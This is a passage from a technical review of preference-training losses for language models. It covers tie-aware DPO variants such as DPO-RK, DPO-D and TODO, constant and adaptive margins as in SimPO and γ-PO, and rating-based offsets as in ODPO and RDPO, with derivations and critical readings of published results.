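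The summaries give better evidence because the methods can be compared at similar, low divergences. At a divergence of about 10, DPO-D won 67.2 per cent of comparisons and DPO on clear pairs won 63.7 per cent. At about 6, DPO-RK won 65.6 per cent and DPO on clear pairs won 59.0 per cent. With 256 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but results at neighbouring values of β are consistent.

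The divergence is not lower at every β. With β = 0.3 on the summaries, it was 10.0 for DPO on clear pairs, 4.5 for DPO with ties, 12.5 for DPO-RK and 22.5 for DPO-D. Once the gap is positive, DPO-RK and DPO-D widen it more strongly on wins than DPO does, and on a dataset with few ties this can outweigh the pull towards the reference.

On French–English, the four methods scored about the same, with best BLEURT scores between 76.4 and 76.6. On COMET, which was not used to choose the pairs, DPO scored 86.5 with or without ties, DPO-D 86.3 and DPO-RK 86.1. Two of the nine DPO-RK models produced translations about 1.6 times as long as the references.

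### One label or two

DPO-D at ν = 1 is plain DPO with half the β and ties labelled both ways. The Chinese–English runs therefore allow a comparison that Chen and colleagues do not make. A DPO-D run at β = 0.4 and a DPO run at β = 0.2 use the same loss on the same pairs, and differ only in whether each tied pair is labelled one way or both ways (and in how the copies fall into batches).

| β in plain DPO terms | Ties labelled one way (DPO): BLEURT / KL | Ties labelled both ways (DPO-D): BLEURT / KL |
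|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.0 / 51.3 | 66.6 / 42.7 |
| 0.2 | 66.6 / 36.4 | 67.1 / 17.0 |
| 0.3 | 66.6 / 26.2 | 66.9 / 26.9 |
| 0.4 | 66.6 / 18.2 | 67.1 / 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 66.4 / 15.5 | 67.0 / 10.1 |

Labelling ties both ways was better at every β, by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and usually at a lower divergence. On the summaries, the win rate at the three matching values of β rose from 63.7 to 64.8 per cent, from 63.3 to 71.5 per cent and from 57.4 to 66.0 per cent. Ties therefore seem to harm plain DPO because they are given an arbitrary label, and a developer could avoid this harm without a new likelihood. All of these runs used one random seed, so the exact differences deserve little weight, but every difference favoured labelling ties both ways.

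A few thousand ties are too few for the arbitrary labels to cancel out completely, as they would with unlimited data, and a large network can fit what remains. In a check on the summaries at β = 0.3, Chen and colleagues reversed the winner and loser in every tied pair. Plain DPO won 58.6 per cent of comparisons with the original labels and 60.9 per cent with the reversed ones, while DPO-RK and DPO-D won 68.0 and 68.8 per cent. The model evidently could learn little from the human verdicts on those pairs.

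### Gaps on unseen pairs

Chen and colleagues next tested whether the models could recognise ties they had not seen. They built 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs from another Chinese–English test set and computed each model's reward gap on every pair. For β = 0.1, the table shows the mean gap on clear pairs, the standard deviation of the gaps on each kind of pair, and how accurately the Rao–Kupper probabilities classified pairs as wins or ties.

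| Method and data | Clear pairs: mean gap ± spread | Tied pairs: spread | Accuracy: all / clear / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 13.2 | 60.1 / 87.1 / 33.1 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 4.8 | 67.0 / 72.0 / 62.1 |
| DPO-RK | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 1.3 | 73.1 / 74.5 / 71.7 |
| DPO-D | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 2.0 | not applicable |

The DPO model trained only on clear pairs produced implicit reward gaps between equally good translations that were as wide as those between the best and worst of 32 samples. For most ties, the resulting Bradley–Terry probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Anyone using these rewards to compare translations would therefore see strong preferences where BLEURT scores showed no difference in quality.

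The accuracy figures partly reflect the scale of the gaps. With ν = 3, Rao–Kupper makes a tie the most likely outcome only when the gap is below 0.85 in size, so a model whose gaps are generally large will rarely have one below that cutoff. Chen and colleagues did not rescale the gaps or choose a separate cutoff for each model. About half of the improvement, from 60.1 to 67.0 per cent, came from adding ties to plain DPO.

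The spreads are more convincing because they can be compared within each model. DPO-RK's gaps varied less than a third as much on ties as on clear pairs, whereas those of the DPO model trained on both kinds of pair varied more on ties. Smaller gaps in general therefore cannot explain the difference. When scored with Davidson's probabilities, DPO-D classified 73.8 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 65.3 and 71.0 per cent for the two plain DPO models.

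### TODO, a second Rao–Kupper loss

Guo and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method, TODO (tie-rank oriented direct preference optimisation). Their tie-rank oriented Bradley–Terry model is the Rao–Kupper model in different notation, and TODO's two losses match those of DPO-RK. The main difference is that TODO sets the threshold α to 0.5 instead of log 3 ≈ 1.10. This makes ν 1.65, so equally good responses tie 24 per cent of the time instead of half. A tie is then never the most likely outcome, whatever the gap, so TODO would never predict a tie even though it can train on them.

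They chose α to keep the initial losses moderate. At the start of training, when d is zero, they allowed a win loss of at most 1.0 and a tie loss of at most 1.5, which restricts α to between about 0.45 and 0.54. The limit on the tie loss has little justification, because part of that loss is the constant −log(ν² − 1), which has no effect on training.

Chen and colleagues added tied translations to a fixed set of clear pairs, whereas Guo and colleagues kept the total at 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and replaced 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of them with ties, meaning pairs with equal GPT-4 scores. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B for three epochs with β = 0.01. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in conversation, and average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

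| Share of ties | Mistral, MT-Bench: DPO / TODO | Mistral, six tests: DPO / TODO | Llama 3, MT-Bench: DPO / TODO | Llama 3, six tests: DPO / TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 / 6.74 | 66.2 / 71.0 | 6.69 / 6.74 | 70.8 / 71.0 |
| 10% | 6.35 / 6.62 | 70.6 / 71.1 | 6.52 / 6.67 | 70.7 / 70.9 |
| 20% | 6.20 / 6.41 | 70.8 / 71.2 | 6.73 / 6.91 | 70.4 / 71.0 |
| 30% | 6.14 / 6.24 | 65.6 / 67.4 | 6.71 / 6.69 | 70.5 / 71.1 |

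TODO beat DPO in 15 of the 16 comparisons, including all four with no ties in the data, where its loss is just DPO with a fixed offset. Ties can't explain those four wins, which include the largest difference in the table. Adding ties made little difference to TODO. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell steadily as the share of ties rose. On the six tests, the best mixture beat TODO without ties by 0.15 points for Mistral and 0.10 for Llama 3. Plain DPO's score on Mistral varied by about five points with no clear relation to the share of ties, which suggests that single runs are too noisy to show effects this small.

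Guo and colleagues also used human ties from Chatbot Arena votes, which are a better test than equal GPT-4 scores. They measured how often Mistral-7B ranked held-out responses correctly. When ties made up 17 per cent of the training data, plain DPO's accuracy fell from 77.5 to 76.3 per cent and TODO's rose from 76.8 to 78.5. These TODO figures match the paper's sensitivity test results for α = 0.1. At the stated α = 0.5, accuracy rose only from 77.5 to 77.9 per cent. If the test set had 1,500 pairs, like their UltraFeedback test set, each figure would have a standard error of 1.1 points.

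In the same sensitivity test, training diverged at α = 0.8 on the UltraFeedback data without ties, and at α = 1.2 on three of the four datasets. Chen and colleagues trained at α = 1.10 and did not report divergence. The difference may be due to β, since a gap of 1 requires the log-odds of two responses to move by 100 at β = 0.01 but by only 10 at β = 0.1. A threshold that suits one β may therefore be far too large for another, even though the threshold is supposed to describe how annotators judge.

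### Automatic ties and a fixed ν

Chen and colleagues had no human ties, because they knew of no substantial preference dataset that recorded them. Neither tie model would generate the data that their procedure produces. There are 496 possible pairs among 32 translations, so the closest two nearly always have almost identical scores. The procedure labels that pair a tie and the best-and-worst pair a win, and omits all the pairs in between. Equally good translations therefore tie every time in these data, whereas Rao–Kupper with ν = 3 and Davidson with ν = 1 imply that they tie half the time. Chen and colleagues say that these values worked well without tuning and that better ones may exist. Their results show that the losses are useful for training, but cannot show that either model describes how people declare ties.

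The ties in the summarisation data have a different weakness. A person had chosen a winner in each of those pairs, but the pairs were counted as ties because a model trained on those choices gave the two summaries similar scores. Similar scores may mean that the summaries are equally good, or that they don't reflect a difference the person noticed.

For the final version of the paper, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Chen and colleagues made ties in two further ways. In a second Chinese–English dataset, a tie was a pair of translations that metrics ranked in different orders. This is closer to incomparability than to equality, because each translation may be better in a different respect. The other experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model they trained, solved 70.9 per cent of these problems before preference training. When all eight sampled solutions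 to a problem were correct, the researchers picked two at random as a tie.

Chen and colleagues report that their methods outperformed plain DPO on both tasks, and they attribute the gain in mathematics to better preservation of correct answers. That fits the population optimum, since a tie between two correct solutions trains the policy to keep their relative odds unchanged. But if each clear pair sets a correct solution against an incorrect one, plain DPO can't train on problems that the model always solves. Ties would add those problems, and the extra coverage could account for part of the gain.

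### A pull towards the reference, or better use of features

Training on ties seems to do more than hold the policy near the reference, which a developer could also do by raising β. In the summarisation runs, DPO-D beat plain DPO trained on clear pairs at equal divergence.

Suppose the reward gap is d = aq + bs, where q is the difference in quality between two responses, s is the difference in length, and a and b are weights that training adjusts from zero. In every clear pair the better response is also longer, with q = s = 1. The loss then depends only on a + b, so training raises both weights equally. On a new pair where the better response is shorter, q = 1 and s = −1, so the gap is a − b = 0 and the model ranks neither response higher. Tied pairs with q = 0 and s = 1, labelled both ways, have their lowest loss at b = 0. Adding them to the training data therefore moves weight from length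 to quality, and the gap on the new pair becomes positive. A larger β would limit the use of both features without favouring quality.

The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, which presents an ICML paper, makes a general version of this argument. It claims that DPO and RLHF put weight on every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even with correct labels and unlimited data. It proposes adding pairs of equally valuable options to ordinary DPO, with random labels or labels in both directions, without changing the loss. The paper proves that this lowers the weight on irrelevant features if some of the tied pairs differ in them. The reduction grows with the share of ties, and near-ties work almost as well as exact ones.

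In the accompanying experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose one of two hotels for a user from information about both. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* reports that ties made the trained models rely less on irrelevant features and generalise better to new situations. Chen and colleagues saw performance fall when they gave ties to plain DPO, but the two results may not conflict, because Chen and colleagues gave each tie a single label, based on a tiny difference in BLEURT, and tested on the kind of text the model had trained on, where a misleading feature may still be useful.

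The example also shows that the ties worth collecting are between responses that differ clearly in features such as length, tone or format. A tie between two responses that differ by a comma has almost no effect on the weights for those features. If a careful judge finds a long answer and a short one equally good, that tie strongly affects the weight for length. The result depends on the judge. A discussion of the post points out that if annotators can judge only whether two answers look equally good after close study, ties can remove features that impress a hasty reader but not those that also deceive a careful one.

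## What subtracting a constant margin does to the likelihood

The win loss in DPO-RK is −log σ(d − α). Many developers use the same formula on data without ties, subtracting a constant margin m from the reward gap d of every pair and minimising −log σ(d − m). With m = 1, the gradient that pushes d upward has magnitude 0.73 at d = 0 instead of 0.50, and d must be larger before the gradient gets close to zero. Some papers justify the margin as a claim about how people judge responses, and others as a device for training classifiers.

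### The probability of a clear win

Amini and colleagues give the first justification. In the random utility model, each reward has a random error, and the difference between the two rewards with errors included is above zero with probability σ(d) and above m with probability σ(d − m). The error in this difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so with a margin of 1 the better response must win by a little over half a standard deviation.

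This is also the Rao–Kupper win probability with α = m, which Chen and colleagues describe as the Bradley–Terry curve shifted by the threshold. With a positive margin, the two responses' win probabilities sum to less than one. At d = 1 and m = 1, the first response wins clearly with probability σ(0) = 0.50 and the second with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. The remaining 0.38 is the probability that neither wins clearly, which Rao and Kupper assign to ties.

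If annotators had to pick a winner, their data contain no such third outcome, and a likelihood for those data needs two probabilities that sum to one. The margin loss doesn't have them. It splits into two terms:

−log σ(d − m) = −log P(win | no tie) − log P(no tie).

The first term alone is the correct Rao–Kupper loss for data with the ties removed. The second is smallest when ties are least likely, so it pushes the gap further from zero, whether the gap is positive or negative. Together they give the correct likelihood only if annotators could have declared a tie on every pair but never did.

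### Four estimates from the same votes

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A to B, and the rest prefer B. The average margin loss is

−p log σ(d − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−d − m),

and setting its slope to zero gives the population optimum:

p σ(m − d) = (1 − p) σ(m + d).

In terms of ρ = exp(d) and ν = exp(m), this becomes ρ(ρ + ν)/(1 + νρ) = p/(1 − p), which is the DPO-RK optimum with the share of ties set to zero. For p = 0.7 and m = 1, it reduces to ρ² − 3.62ρ − 2.33 = 0. The positive root is 4.18, so d = 1.43. The table compares this gap with estimates from other accounts of the same votes.

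| Model or loss (m = α = 1) | Gap at p = 0.6 | Gap at p = 0.7 | Gap at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant margin | 0.73 | 1.43 | 3.10 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Rao–Kupper, ties dropped | 0.28 | 0.58 | 1.57 |
| Rao–Kupper, ties settled by a coin toss | 0.51 | 1.05 | 2.57 |

If the dataset's curators dropped the ties, the margin moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Removing ties exaggerates the preference, so the correct fit lowers the gap from 0.85 to 0.58, while the margin raises it to 1.43. The formulas for the two adjustments differ only in the sign of the log term. The log-odds of the votes equal d + log((1 + νρ)/(ν + ρ)) when ties are missing, and d − log((1 + νρ)/(ν + ρ)) at the optimum of the margin loss.

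The margin is easier to justify if annotators toss a coin when they see no difference. Those tosses shrink the apparent preference, and the correct fit is then 1.05, which is above 0.85, but a margin equal to the annotators' threshold overshoots it.

The fitted margin model also describes the votes badly. At d = 1.43 it predicts 61 per cent clear wins, 8 per cent clear losses and 31 per cent ties, but the data contain no ties. It also predicts 7.5 clear wins for every clear loss, whereas the data contain 2.3 wins for every loss.

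For DPO, much of this distortion is equivalent to lowering β. A margin m multiplies small gaps by (1 + exp(m))/2, which is 1.86 for m = 1. On close votes, training with β = 0.1 and this margin therefore has about the same target policy as plain DPO with β of about 0.054. The equivalence is only approximate because the margin never adds more than m to a gap. With m = 1, the gap grows by 81 per cent at p = 0.6 but only 41 per cent at p = 0.9. Slight majorities therefore gain relative to large ones, which weakens the information that vote shares carry about preference strength.

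On a pair with a single label, no finite d minimises the margin loss, just as with the DPO loss. Subtracting the margin m multiplies the DPO gradient on each pair by (1 + exp(d))/(1 + exp(d − m)), which mostly strengthens training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. For m = 1, this factor is near 1 on a badly misranked pair, 1.46 at d = 0 and close to 2.72 on a pair ranked correctly by a wide gap.

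### The margin as a training target

None of this matters if the margin isn't meant to describe annotators. In classification, a developer may require the right class to outscore the wrong one by a margin, because a classifier that barely separates its training examples may fail on new ones. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) adopt this view in *SimPO*, treating the winning and losing responses as the two classes. A loss chosen for this reason need not be a likelihood, so its user can't assume that σ(d − m) is the probability of a preference.

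The word "target" fits some losses better than others. SLiC-HF, an earlier method, uses a hinge loss, max(0, m − d), which stops widening the gap d once it reaches m. Identity preference optimisation uses a squared loss, (d − m)², which pulls the gap back if it goes past m. The logistic margin loss keeps widening the gap past m. With m = 1, the three losses have the following target gaps.

| Share preferring A | Hinge | Squared | Logistic |
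|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.10 |
| 1.0 | 1 or more | 1 | unbounded |

SimPO's logistic loss keeps pushing the winner and loser apart after the winner leads by the margin. The push is half its maximum when the gap equals the margin, falls to 5 per cent when the gap is 3 beyond it, and never reaches zero. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which links preference training to confident errors, derives the gradient of this loss but wrongly concludes that the push lasts only until the winner leads by the margin.

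The argument from classification also holds only if something limits the size of the gaps. If a network can double every gap by scaling up its outputs, it can meet any margin without ranking any new pair better. In practice, a small learning rate and a single pass through the data limit the gaps, so the effect of a margin depends on the training schedule and is hard to predict from theory.

Meng and colleagues add in a footnote that such a margin is called a home advantage in Bradley–Terry models. The comparison is misleading because in football the home team is known before the match, whereas SimPO subtracts its margin from whichever response won. If the home team is stronger by d and has a home advantage of h, it wins with probability σ(d + h) and the visitors win with probability σ(−d − h), and the two sum to one. A comparable effect in preference data would be a bias towards whichever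 response appears first on the screen.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, make the analogy explicit by treating the losing response as the home team and writing the win probability as exp(r_w)/(exp(r_w) + h exp(r_l)). But nobody knows which response is the home team until the annotator has chosen. Their formula is the Rao–Kupper win probability with ν = h, without the tie probability needed to make the outcome probabilities sum to one.

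### SimPO

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) is the best-known method with a constant margin. Meng and colleagues designed it to fix a mismatch in DPO, whose reward compares the policy with the reference, although the reference plays no part when the trained model writes an answer. They found that in almost half of the training pairs where DPO's reward favoured the winner, the trained model still gave the loser the higher average log-probability per token. SimPO makes this average the reward and drops the reference policy:

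−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is the margin. The difference between the first two terms, called g here, replaces d. It has another meaning, because at g = 0 the policy gives the two responses the same average log-probability, whatever the reference policy gave them. Among the tuned settings for the four main experiments, the largest margin was γ = 1.6, with β = 2.0. A gap equal to that margin means that the winner's tokens are, in geometric average, exp(0.8) or 2.2 times as probable as the loser's.

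Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback prompts. In the "Base" runs they started from models fine-tuned on open data and used the dataset's own responses. In the "Instruct" runs they started from the developers' finished chat models, sampled five responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst according to PairRM. They measured quality mainly with AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own on 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder prompts. AlpacaEval 2 scores below are win rates corrected for length.

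SimPO beat DPO in all four settings. For Mistral, Meng and colleagues also removed each part of SimPO in turn and, in a later appendix, added a margin to DPO.

| Method | Mistral-Base: AlpacaEval 2 / Arena-Hard (%) | Mistral-Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 / Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 |
| DPO with a constant margin | 15.2 / 10.3 | 23.0 / 14.7 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
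| SimPO, γ = 0 | 16.8 / 11.7 | 30.9 / 20.5 |
| SimPO, no length normalisation | 11.9 / 9.4 | 19.1 / 16.3 |

The margin accounts for 4.7 of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in the Base setting, but only 1.2 of 5.3 points in the Instruct setting. The standard error of an AlpacaEval 2 win rate is about 1.2 to 1.4 points, so the effect in the Instruct setting could be chance. The tuned margin is also larger in the Base setting, at 1.6 compared with 0.3. Length normalisation matters more than the margin in both settings. The Base result may be unreliable, since Li and colleagues got 17.7 per cent when they tuned and trained SimPO in that setting, which is not far above the original figure without a margin.

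Raising γ increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. Larger margins also made the gaps between winning and losing responses more spread out and lowered the average log-probability of the winning responses. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, which the model can widen by making both less likely, as long as the losing response's probability falls further. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between capturing the true rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated. They acknowledge that the margin needs manual tuning and a firmer theoretical basis.

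Meng and colleagues suggest that a margin helps SimPO and not DPO because DPO already has one for each pair. Grouping the reference terms turns DPO's loss into a loss on the policy's log-probabilities with the margin β log π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_ref(y_l|x). But this margin is negative when the reference policy favours the losing response, and DPO then requires less separation, so the margin doesn't serve as a safety distance.

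The population optimum suggests another explanation. If a margin acts much like a smaller β, it should add little when the developer has already tuned β over a wide range. Meng and colleagues tried β values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO but listed only 2.0 and 2.5 in their main search for SimPO. On close votes, γ = 1.6 with β = 2.0 is equivalent to no margin with β of about 0.67, far below the values in that search. They also report that a smaller β can raise SimPO's win rate in the Mistral-Base setting, where the margin helped most. A run with γ = 0 and β near 0.7 would show how much of the benefit comes from the margin itself.

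The evidence for constant margins in DPO is mixed. TODO beat plain DPO even when trained on data without ties, where its threshold is just a constant margin. But Guo and colleagues used a single β, so those gains could also reflect a change in the effective β.

### Margins set by the model's own gaps

A single γ sets the same margin for a pair of nearly equal answers as for a pair in which one answer is dangerous. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, illustrate this with advice on stress at work. Weekend hikes and stretching at the desk are about equally good suggestions, whereas drinking more alcohol is clearly worse. Their method, γ-PO, gives each pair its own margin γᵢ, which is larger where the model already scores the two answers far apart and smaller where it scores them close together. They regard close scores as a sign that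 the label is doubtful.

At each training step, the algorithm computes the current gaps gᵢ for a batch and adds recent gaps from a queue, for a total of n = 256. It then divides a fixed total margin among them, with mean γ₀, by minimising

average of −log σ(gᵢ − γᵢ) + τ KL(p ‖ uniform),

where pᵢ = γᵢ/(nγ₀) is a pair's share of the total. The first term moves margin towards pairs that can bear it cheaply, which are those with wide gaps. The second keeps the shares nearly equal, more strictly when τ is large. After twenty rounds of updates the algorithm fixes the margins and takes an ordinary training step on −log σ(gᵢ − γᵢ). The procedure works with DPO's gap or SimPO's and adds less than 1 per cent to the average training time.

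Sun and colleagues tested it on four chat models. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to pick the best and worst of five sampled responses. The table gives the average of two AlpacaEval 2 win rates (raw and corrected for length) and the Arena-Hard win rate.

| Model | DPO | DPO with γ-PO | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
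| Mistral-7B | 19.9 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.6 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.5 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 46.0 |

The average improvement of 4.4 per cent in the γ-PO abstract is relative to the best competing method on each measure, not in percentage points. Still, γ-PO improved both base methods on all four models, a more consistent result than one would expect from chance alone.

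It is less certain that the adaptive part produces these gains. At the solution of the margin problem, γ₀σ(γᵢ − gᵢ) + τ log(γᵢ/γ₀) has the same value for every pair. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the largest margin is at most exp(γ₀/τ) times the smallest. Sun and colleagues list γ₀ = 0.15 and τ = 10 for Mistral, so the largest margin can exceed the smallest by at most 1.5 per cent. For Qwen, with γ₀ = 0.3 and τ = 3, the limit is 10.5 per cent. The listed γ₀ values may be margins divided by β, as in SimPO's public code. In that case, the largest margin could be up to 2.7 times the smallest for Qwen, but still only 4 per cent larger for Mistral.

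Such a small variation is unlikely to explain Mistral's gain of 2.1 points. The mean margin of 0.15 may matter more, because it is half the smallest value Sun and colleagues list in their search for plain SimPO. A run of SimPO with a constant margin of 0.15 would separate the two effects.

The γ-PO paper's test with wrong labels doesn't settle the matter either. γ-PO led SimPO by 2.1 points on Mistral's original training data, by 1.4 with 10 per cent of the labels reversed, and by 1.6 with 20 per cent reversed. If the method's main benefit were protection from bad labels, its lead should have grown.

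Sun and colleagues also argue that γ-PO amounts to label smoothing, which treats each label as having a small probability ε of being wrong, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs. When the model ranks a pair correctly, their formula gives ε the same sign as γᵢ − γ₀. An ambiguous pair with a small positive gap gets a margin below the mean, so its ε is negative, which is the opposite of smoothing. The interpretation holds for ambiguous pairs only if the model ranks them incorrectly.

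A narrow gap doesn't reliably indicate a doubtful label. The responses may be equally good, or the model may not yet have learned a difference that is obvious to people. In the second case, γ-PO weakens the training signal on the pairs from which the model has most to learn. When a pair has several votes, γ-PO also widens the gap more than a constant margin does, because it gives the larger margin to votes for the response that the model scores higher.

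Neither SimPO nor γ-PO takes a strength label as input. PairRM and ArmoRM scored every sampled response, and UltraFeedback came with GPT-4's scores, but the losses use only which response ranked higher. Swapping "slightly better" and "much better" throughout such a dataset would therefore not change training, and the gains are not evidence that preference strength is useful. However, a margin that carries no information about strength raised one of SimPO's win rates by almost five points, which sets a standard for methods that use strength. To show that strength labels help, an experiment has to compare margins based on them with a constant margin of the same average size, and tune β for both.

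## Offsets that grow with preference strength

The practice of setting the margin from human strength labels goes back to the reward models behind Llama 2, the chat models that Meta released in 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained these reward models by minimising

−log σ(r_w − r_l − m),

where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the winner and the loser, and the margin m is larger for a "significantly better" winner than for a "slightly better" one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with separate ratings, in which a winner rated 5 and a loser rated 2 get a margin of 3. That conversion is a strong assumption. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 3 means winning 95 per cent of comparisons, and three points on a five-point scale may mean something quite different.

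Touvron and colleagues found that the margin helped mainly on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart, and that it pushed rewards towards extreme values. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed it for Llama 3 because the improvement diminished as the preference data grew. This is plausibly because the frequency of wins among similar pairs in a large dataset already indicates preference strength, so a separate label adds less. Most developers still keep only the direction of each preference, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes no standard way of using its strength.

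### An offset for DPO

Amini and colleagues brought the idea to DPO. Their method, DPO with an offset (ODPO), minimises

−log σ(d − Δ), with Δ = c f(s).

Here, s is the winner's score minus the loser's, f is an increasing function and c is a coefficient (written α in the paper). Setting c = 0 gives plain DPO. The scores can come from a classifier, a program or human raters.

The justification for these offsets applies the random utility argument for a constant margin to each pair separately, so that σ(d − Δ) is the probability that the winner seems better by more than Δ. But an annotator who calls a response "slightly better" reports both that she noticed a difference and that it was small, and the argument accounts only for the first. The loss for her label is lower at d = 10 than at d = 1, so minimising it never shrinks a gap that is too large. A weak label only reduces the pressure to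 widen the gap, compared with a strong one.

ODPO is also related to softmax-margin, a loss that Gimpel and Smith introduced in 2010. In softmax-margin training, every wrong answer has a cost, and the developer adds this cost to the answer's score before computing the probability of the right one. With a single wrong answer of cost Δ, that probability is

exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l + Δ)) = σ(d − Δ).

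The handicap forces the model to separate the right answer further from the costly ones. Amini and colleagues point out that the two losses are equivalent only when Δ ≥ 0, because costs cannot be negative.

Their main experiments use Δ = log s, which can be negative. Substituting it into the loss gives

log(1 + s exp(−d)).

When s is a whole number, this is the loss for choosing the winner from a set that also contains s copies of the loser. The offset is zero at s = 1 and negative below that. At d = 0 the upward push on the gap is s/(1 + s), compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. It is 0.67 for s = 2 but only 0.01 for s = 0.01, so pairs with nearly equal scores have almost no effect on training.

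### Film reviews, toxicity and summaries

Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation between 0 and 0.5 if it was negative and between 1.5 and 2 if it was positive, depending on the classifier's confidence. The higher-scoring continuation in each pair was the winner. Continuations with opposite sentiment therefore differ by 1 to 2 points and get an offset between 0 and 0.69, while those with the same sentiment differ by at most half a point and get an offset of −0.69 or lower.

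The team trained DPO and ODPO with 14 values of β between 0.1 and 5, sampled twice from each model, and looked for the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and KL divergence from the reference model. A result counted as a best trade-off if no other result was better on both. ODPO produced all of the best trade-offs with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66 per cent of them with 7,500. These percentages don't show the size of ODPO's advantage, but an appendix gives averages for β = 0.5 and results for SLiC-HF, the hinge loss with a constant margin.

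| Training pairs | SLiC-HF: positive sentiment / KL | DPO: positive sentiment / KL | ODPO: positive sentiment / KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.81 / 3.56 | 0.83 / 4.13 | 0.87 / 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 / 209 | 0.86 / 32.3 | 0.89 / 18.7 |

ODPO was better on both measures at every size. Its gain in sentiment over DPO was 0.03 or 0.04 throughout, so these figures give little support to the claim that an offset helps most when data are scarce.

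With 5,000 pairs, Amini and colleagues compared the log offset with the raw score difference and with the difference between the logarithms of the two scores. All three did better than DPO. The log offset reached a sentiment of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4, the raw difference needed a divergence of about 1, and the difference of logarithms fell in between. Only the log offset can be negative, which weakens training on pairs with nearly equal scores. Much of its advantage may therefore come from ignoring these near-ties, whose preference labels are almost arbitrary. Running plain DPO without those pairs would test this.

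With 7,500 pairs and β = 0.5, larger values of the coefficient c gave more positive reviews and more divergence, and the best sentiment came at c = 1, the largest value tested. The experiment did not include DPO with a constant offset, so it can't separate the effect of varying the offset from the effect of having one. The setup also favours ODPO, because one classifier chose the winners and set the offsets, and the evaluation measured the same quality.

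In the second experiment, GPT-Neo-2.7B learned to avoid toxic continuations of 10,000 prompts, and a toxicity classifier supplied the scores. ODPO produced all the best trade-offs with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57 per cent of them with 10,000. On the two smaller datasets, ODPO nearly halved toxicity while DPO barely changed it, but with 10,000 pairs DPO came close to ODPO. Adding 11 per cent more data rarely improves a method that much, so DPO's failures on the smaller datasets may have had more to do with the length or settings of training than with the lack of information about preference strength.

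Only the third experiment used human ratings. People had rated summaries in the TL;DR dataset for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and Amini and colleagues used the log of the difference between two ratings as the offset. A one-point difference gives an offset of 0, two points give 0.69 and six give 1.79. The researchers trained GPT-J-6B with β = 0.5 and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries of 100 test posts with human-written ones. ODPO had a higher average win rate than DPO at all five sampling temperatures (settings for how random the output is), and the difference was significant at temperatures 0 and 0.5.

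The direct comparison between ODPO and DPO is less convincing. ODPO beat DPO in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of comparisons as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. With 100 posts, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so only 62 per cent is clearly above 50.

### The rating as a second reward

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, reach the same kind of loss without any claim about perceived differences. They change what the policy should maximise. Alongside the annotators' unknown reward r, they add a known rating r̂ for each response:

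E_π[ r(x, y) + (β/β₁) r̂(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The new coefficient β₁ sets how much the rating counts, and a smaller β₁ means more trust in it. The solution has the same form as in DPO, with one more factor:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β + r̂(x, y)/β₁ ) / Z(x).

Let g be the rating of the winner minus that of the loser. Solving for r and subtracting, as in DPO, gives a reward difference of d − (β/β₁) g between the two responses. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the loss of rating DPO, or RDPO:

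−log σ( d − (β/β₁) g ).

This is ODPO with f(s) = s and c = β/β₁, although Viano and colleagues do not cite ODPO. Their derivation gives the offset a different meaning. The Bradley–Terry model of the votes is unchanged, and the offset appears because the policy is meant to follow both the votes and the ratings.

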